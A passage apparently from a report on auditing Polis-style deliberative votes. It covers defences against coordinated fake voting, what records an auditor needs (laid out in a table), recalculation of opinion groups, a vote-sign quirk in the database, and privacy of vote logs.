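Hiding the count until voting closes stops an attacker's fake votes from influencing real voters, so each fake vote adds only one vote to the total. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps against a coordinated group. Syed and colleagues simulated coalitions of up to 25% of participants in their process for sharing arguments, but they spread the members evenly through the voting order, so they didn't test an attack by early voters. Choosing participants at random from the population protects a vote better than either measure,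 because a campaign can't send its supporters to a vote they weren't invited to.

### What an auditor needs

An outside auditor has to be able to repeat the count and reconstruct what people saw before they voted. Gelauff's description of standard Polis exports shows that they are much better for the first task than the second.

| Record | What an auditor could check | In standard Polis exports? |
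|---|---|---|
| Every vote, with its time and an anonymous voter code | Totals, and early against late votes | Yes |
| Author, time and final moderation status of each statement | Who supplied the rules | Yes |
| Which statement each person saw, when, and with what probability | Exposure, and the right weights | No |
| Counts, maps or group labels on the screen at each vote | Whether herding was possible | No |
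| Time of and reason for each moderation decision | Whether moderators favoured a side | No |
| Software version and every change of settings | Whether the rules changed midway | No, at most some final settings |
| Opinion groups after each recalculation | Whether the groups were stable | Only the last set |
| Identity checks, and votes removed as fraudulent | Whether exclusions were fair | No |

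The missing group history matters because Polis starts each calculation from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, his number matched Polis's in only 70 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily wrong, but the choice between them affects every group-aware consensus score. A convener can avoid this discrepancy by recalculating the groups once, after voting closes, and publishing the code.

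The Polis database stores an agree vote as −1 and a disagree vote as +1, while the exported files use the opposite signs. An auditor who takes data directly from the database without knowing this would rank the most unpopular rules first.

A complete log creates a privacy risk, since a colleague who knows when somebody voted could find that person's answers. The convener can give the exact times to an auditor who agrees to keep them confidential, and publish a version that shows only the order of events. She should also deposit the analysis plan with the auditor before the first vote. The plan should state the size of the independent arm, the cut-off, and the difference between arms that would count as evidence of influence. Otherwise she could choose the test after seeing which rules it would remove.
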